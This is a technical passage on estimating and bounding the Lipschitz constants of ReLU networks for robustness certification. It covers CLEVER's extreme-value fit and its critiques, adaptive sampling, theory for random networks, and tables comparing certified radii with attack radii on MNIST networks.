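For networks that have second derivatives, Luo and colleagues suggest looking for the steepest point by maximising the gradient's length with a standard optimiser. This fails for ReLU networks because the length is constant on each piece, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists and the optimiser has no direction to follow. A search has to jump to other pieces and compare their slopes.

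Hand-picked points may lie on a kink, where automatic differentiation can return the wrong slope. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* that this can happen even for a network whose output is always zero. Random points almost never lie on a kink, but an all-black image always does if the network has no biases.

### CLEVER's extreme-value fit

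CLEVER, a method from Weng and colleagues' 2018 paper on evaluating robustness, is meant to correct for the fact that sampling can miss the largest gradient norm. It draws batches of random points from a ball around the input and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then uses these maxima to estimate the largest norm anywhere in the ball.

The estimate relies on extreme value theory. When the maximum of many independent samples settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only one of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit:

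P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

CLEVER fits a, b and c to the batch maxima and uses the upper limit a as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the margin by a gives the estimated safe radius. The method needs only gradients, so it works on large ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet and Inception-v3.

The fit can only extrapolate from the sampled slopes. In the box of half-width 1.01, nearly every batch has a maximum of exactly 1, and those maxima give no evidence of a slope of √2. A ReLU network has finitely many slopes, so the smooth limiting distribution is only an approximation. The approximation may be good when a region contains very many pieces, but no theorem gives the size of the error for a finite sample. In tests by Jordan and Dimakis, CLEVER's estimates were too low on average for MNIST networks and too high for synthetic data.

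In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Ian Goodfellow sums up the objection: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking means a network's gradients give little information about how its output changes. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels. Its output jumps when a pixel crosses a threshold, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would measure a slope of zero and report an enormous safe radius.

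*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaces a non-differentiable input transformation with a differentiable stand-in during the backward pass, and demonstrates this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. The method handles known input transformations, but the result is still an estimate.

CLEVER can underestimate the steepest slope and still give a radius smaller than the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It divides the margin by its slope estimate, which assumes that the margin falls at that rate all the way, and the margin rarely does. On small MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, the CLEVER radius averaged 0.043 and the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction averaged 0.078, but this gap doesn't show that the slope estimates were high enough.

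### Adaptive sampling

Nazarov and colleagues sample more often where steep slopes seem likely. Their algorithm divides the region into boxes and gives each box the score

m + c·σ·√(ln(t + 1)/k),

where m is the steepest slope found in the box, σ measures the spread of the slopes found there, k is the number of samples in the box, t is the total number of samples and c is a constant. The next sample comes from the box with the highest score. A box can score highly because it contains a steep slope or because it has had few samples. From time to time, the algorithm halves the highest-scoring box along its longest side.

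Dividing the region into equal boxes and sampling them evenly did no better than plain random sampling, while the adaptive version did better than both. The estimate converges to the exact constant as the number of samples grows, but with finitely many samples it is only a lower bound, and the size of the error is unknown.

The advantage probably shrinks as the number of inputs grows. In one set of experiments with seven inputs, the algorithm drew 60,000 samples and divided a box each time the number of samples doubled, 15 times in all. Fifteen divisions can separate parts of a seven-input space, but with a 784-pixel image they would leave the range of nearly every pixel undivided.

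Nazarov and colleagues also compared running times on untrained networks with 64 units per layer, using a 60-second limit. Sampling 50,000 points finished in time on networks with up to 11 hidden layers, LipSDP on those with up to nine, and LipMIP on those with up to three. The sampled values were close to LipMIP's exact values where both were available. The running times aren't directly comparable, because a sampler can always finish by drawing fewer points, whereas LipMIP has to prove that no steeper piece exists.

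### Random networks

For untrained networks, theory can say how far a sampled gradient is likely to be from the constant. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with d inputs, one output and h hidden layers of n units. The weights are random Gaussian numbers, scaled so that each hidden layer preserves the squared length of its input on average. Without biases, and if n is large enough, the global constant is very likely to be of the following size, up to a fixed factor:

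| Input norm | Size of the constant |
|---|---|
| 1-norm | √d · √ln(eh) |
| 2-norm | √d · √ln(eh) |
| ∞-norm | d · √ln(eh) |

The factor √ln(eh) grows very slowly, from 1 for one hidden layer to 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred. The product of layer norms, by contrast, grows exponentially with depth. A wide square matrix with these weights has a 2-norm of about 2.8, so the nine square matrices in a network with ten hidden layers multiply the bound by about 11,600.

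The huge number of pieces hardly raises the constant, because the largest of K random Gaussian values grows only as √(ln K). An earlier proof was based on this fact and a count of activation patterns, but its upper bound contained a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Dirksen and colleagues remove that factor by showing that gradients at nearby points are similar, so neighbouring pieces need not be treated as independent samples.

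For the 2-norm and the ∞-norm, the gradient at any fixed point gives an estimate within a factor of order √ln(eh) of the Lipschitz constant. For the 1-norm, that estimate can be far too small. The gradient at a fixed point resembles a Gaussian vector, whose largest entry is usually between 3 and 4 when there are 784 inputs. The constant is of order √784 = 28, because another linear piece has a gradient with most of its length in a single coordinate.

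The same lower bounds hold for networks with biases. For common bias distributions, the upper bound for the 2-norm becomes √d · (√h + √ln n), up to a fixed factor, so a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds for deep networks.

The matching bounds require the width n to be at least of order d·h⁶·ln(eh). For 784 inputs and ten hidden layers, this is about 2.6 billion units per layer, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorems also apply only to networks at the start of training, and Jordan and Dimakis found that the Lipschitz constant rises during training. Sampled and exact values that agree closely on untrained networks, as in the timing comparison by Nazarov and colleagues, may therefore not agree as closely on trained ones.

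### Bracketing the constant

As in branch and bound, the exact constant lies between a lower and an upper bound. For f on the small box with the ∞-norm, any gradient gives a lower bound of 1, and the linear bounds give an upper bound of 1 after one split. This shows that the constant is exactly 1 without listing the pieces. If the upper bound is 10% above the lower, computing the constant exactly could enlarge the certified radius by at most 10%.

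For small networks and small regions, the lower and upper bounds can be very close. In the 16-input network above, the exact constant at radius 0.05 is 15.71. A larger ball around the same input can't have a smaller constant, so 15.71 is also a lower bound at larger radii. The upper bound is 16.30 at radius 0.1, about 4% higher, and 27.3 at radius 0.2, about 1.7 times as high.

The gap between the upper bound and the sampled value widens quickly with network size. On the MNIST networks of Jordan and Dimakis, which have 60 hidden units, the Fast-Lip bound is about 2.8 times the sampled value, based on the average errors. On the largest MNIST network that Nazarov and colleagues tested, the LipSDP bound was at least 4.6 times the sampled value. Part of the LipSDP gap may arise because LipSDP bounds the global constant rather than the local one.

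Weng and colleagues computed upper and lower bounds on the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction, rather than on the Lipschitz constant. The table shows average ∞-norm radii for 100 MNIST images and networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer. The layer counts include the output layer.

| Layers | Certified by layer norms | Certified by Fast-Lip | CLEVER estimate | Smallest successful attack |
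|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00263 | 0.0251 | 0.0708 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.0124 | 0.0717 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0793 | 0.130 |

The attack radius is about 5 times the radius that Fast-Lip certifies with two layers, 12 times with three and 49 times with four. The ratio grows almost entirely because the certified radius shrinks, while the attacks succeed at about the same distance in every row.

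For the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet networks, Shi and colleagues report only upper bounds. A lower bound would take a single backward pass, but it might be thousands of times smaller than the upper bound. Their method doesn't yet scale to ImageNet networks with tens of convolutional layers, such as ResNets. CLEVER can estimate a local constant for these networks, but a guaranteed upper bound has to come from a much looser method, such as the product of layer norms.
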